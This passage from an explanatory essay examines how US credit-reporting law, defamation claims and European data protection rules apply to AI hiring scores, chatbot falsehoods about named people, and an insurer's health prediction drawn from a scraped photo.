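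These rights apply only where a consumer reporting agency is involved, meaning a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Scraping data from the web does not exempt a company. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold employers profiles, built partly from social media, without following the Act.

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, want a court to apply the same law to AI scores. They sued Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software, in California on 20 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they claim that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five, and discarded those with low scores before a human saw their applications. They object that applicants had no chance to see the information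 and correct it, as Fortune (2026) also explains, and do not allege that the scores were biased.

The case has since moved to a federal court, according to Akin (2026). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that it supplies software for employers' internal use, and that this software analyses information the applicants provided themselves. If so, Eightfold is a software supplier and not a consumer reporting agency. The plaintiffs dispute the central fact of where the data comes from. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports their allegation that the company compiles data from social media and other online sources.

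Official guidance no longer favours the applicants. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a circular that applied the FCRA to outside companies' reports and scores about workers, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025. The court may also have few earlier rulings to follow, since FindLaw describes the lawsuit as one of the first to challenge AI hiring tools.

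A victory for the applicants would help people whom a company like Eightfold scores, but it would probably not help the person with the birthmark. An insurer that scrapes photos and runs a downloaded model on its own computers receives no report from anyone. The model's developer has never assembled information about the person, so Eightfold's defence applies more clearly to the developer than to Eightfold itself. If the insurer instead bought the same prediction from a data broker, the broker would probably count as a consumer reporting agency, and the person could get a notice, ask for the file and dispute it.

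Even where the FCRA applies, people may have to wait for harm before they can sue. The credit bureau TransUnion compared only first and last names and marked some people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 had the same kind of false alert in their files but could not claim damages, because nobody outside the company had received the alert.

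### False statements by text generators

A language model can generate a false statement about someone even if no record contains it, and people have responded with defamation claims and data protection complaints.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given the program's warnings and the journalist's doubts. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been at fault or that Walters had suffered any loss, since the journalist never published the claim.

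Other disputes ended without a ruling on whether the company was liable. Microsoft's Bing confused Jeffery Battle, an aerospace consultant, with a man of almost the same name who was convicted in a terrorism case. The error resembles the merged files in credit reporting. A court sent Battle's claim to private arbitration in 2024. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and the company settled in August 2025. A month later, a court in Hamburg provisionally ordered Elon Musk's xAI to stop its Grok chatbot from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group.

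A task force of Europe's national data protection regulators said in May 2024 that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability helps to prevent misunderstandings, but doesn't satisfy the duty under European law to keep personal data accurate. The warnings that helped OpenAI against Walters would therefore not be a complete defence to a complaint like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's.

Defamation law is poorly suited to predictions that a company makes in private, because the person described has to know what the model produced and show that somebody else received it. An employer that used a downloaded language model to write background notes on applicants could keep the notes to itself, and the model's developer would have no copy.

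### Where the insurer could be stopped

The table follows the birthmark photo from the upload to the refusal.

| Step | What could stop the refusal | Does it work if the insurer runs its own model in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The upload distorts the photo | The forum shows the person a preview, and they replace the photo | Yes |
| The insurer copies it | The forum removes the photo or limits access | Only if it acts before the insurer copies the photo |
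| The model classifies it | A hosted provider blocks the photo, or an open-weight model is uncertain about it | Only if the insurer uses the protected model |
| The prediction enters the risk profile | The insurer discloses its source and corrects the entry | Only if it obeys the law or a regulator investigates |
| The insurer refuses cover | A doctor examines the birthmark, or the law forbids refusals based on health | Often, because the applicant knows about the refusal |

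The easiest remedy is a preview, which would let the person see that the image was ruined before anyone else copied it. It needs no cooperation from the insurer and works against every model. It would not help with a credit file or criminal record, because the person usually isn't there when someone creates the error.

Once the insurer has the photo, the middle steps protect the person mainly from companies that make honest mistakes or fear being caught. European law is especially strict because the prediction concerns health. A solely automated decision may use health data only if the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Posting the photo publicly is not enough. The insurer in the example would almost certainly be breaking this rule, but the applicant would have to discover that a model had made the decision.

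A rule that bars the refusal itself avoids that problem. Since 2014, US law has barred most health insurers from turning people away because of their health, so the insurer in the example could not lawfully refuse ordinary health cover even if the diagnosis were correct. The applicant would need to prove only that the insurer had refused someone it had to accept, not that a model existed.

Such a ban does not suit every decision. Life insurers and lenders are allowed to judge risk, and an employer has to choose among applicants. Requiring them to confirm the facts before refusing someone would be more practical. A life insurer could still use a classifier to decide whom to examine, but it would need a doctor's report before rejecting anyone for melanoma. A regulator could check for that report in the files of rejected applicants without knowing which model the insurer used.
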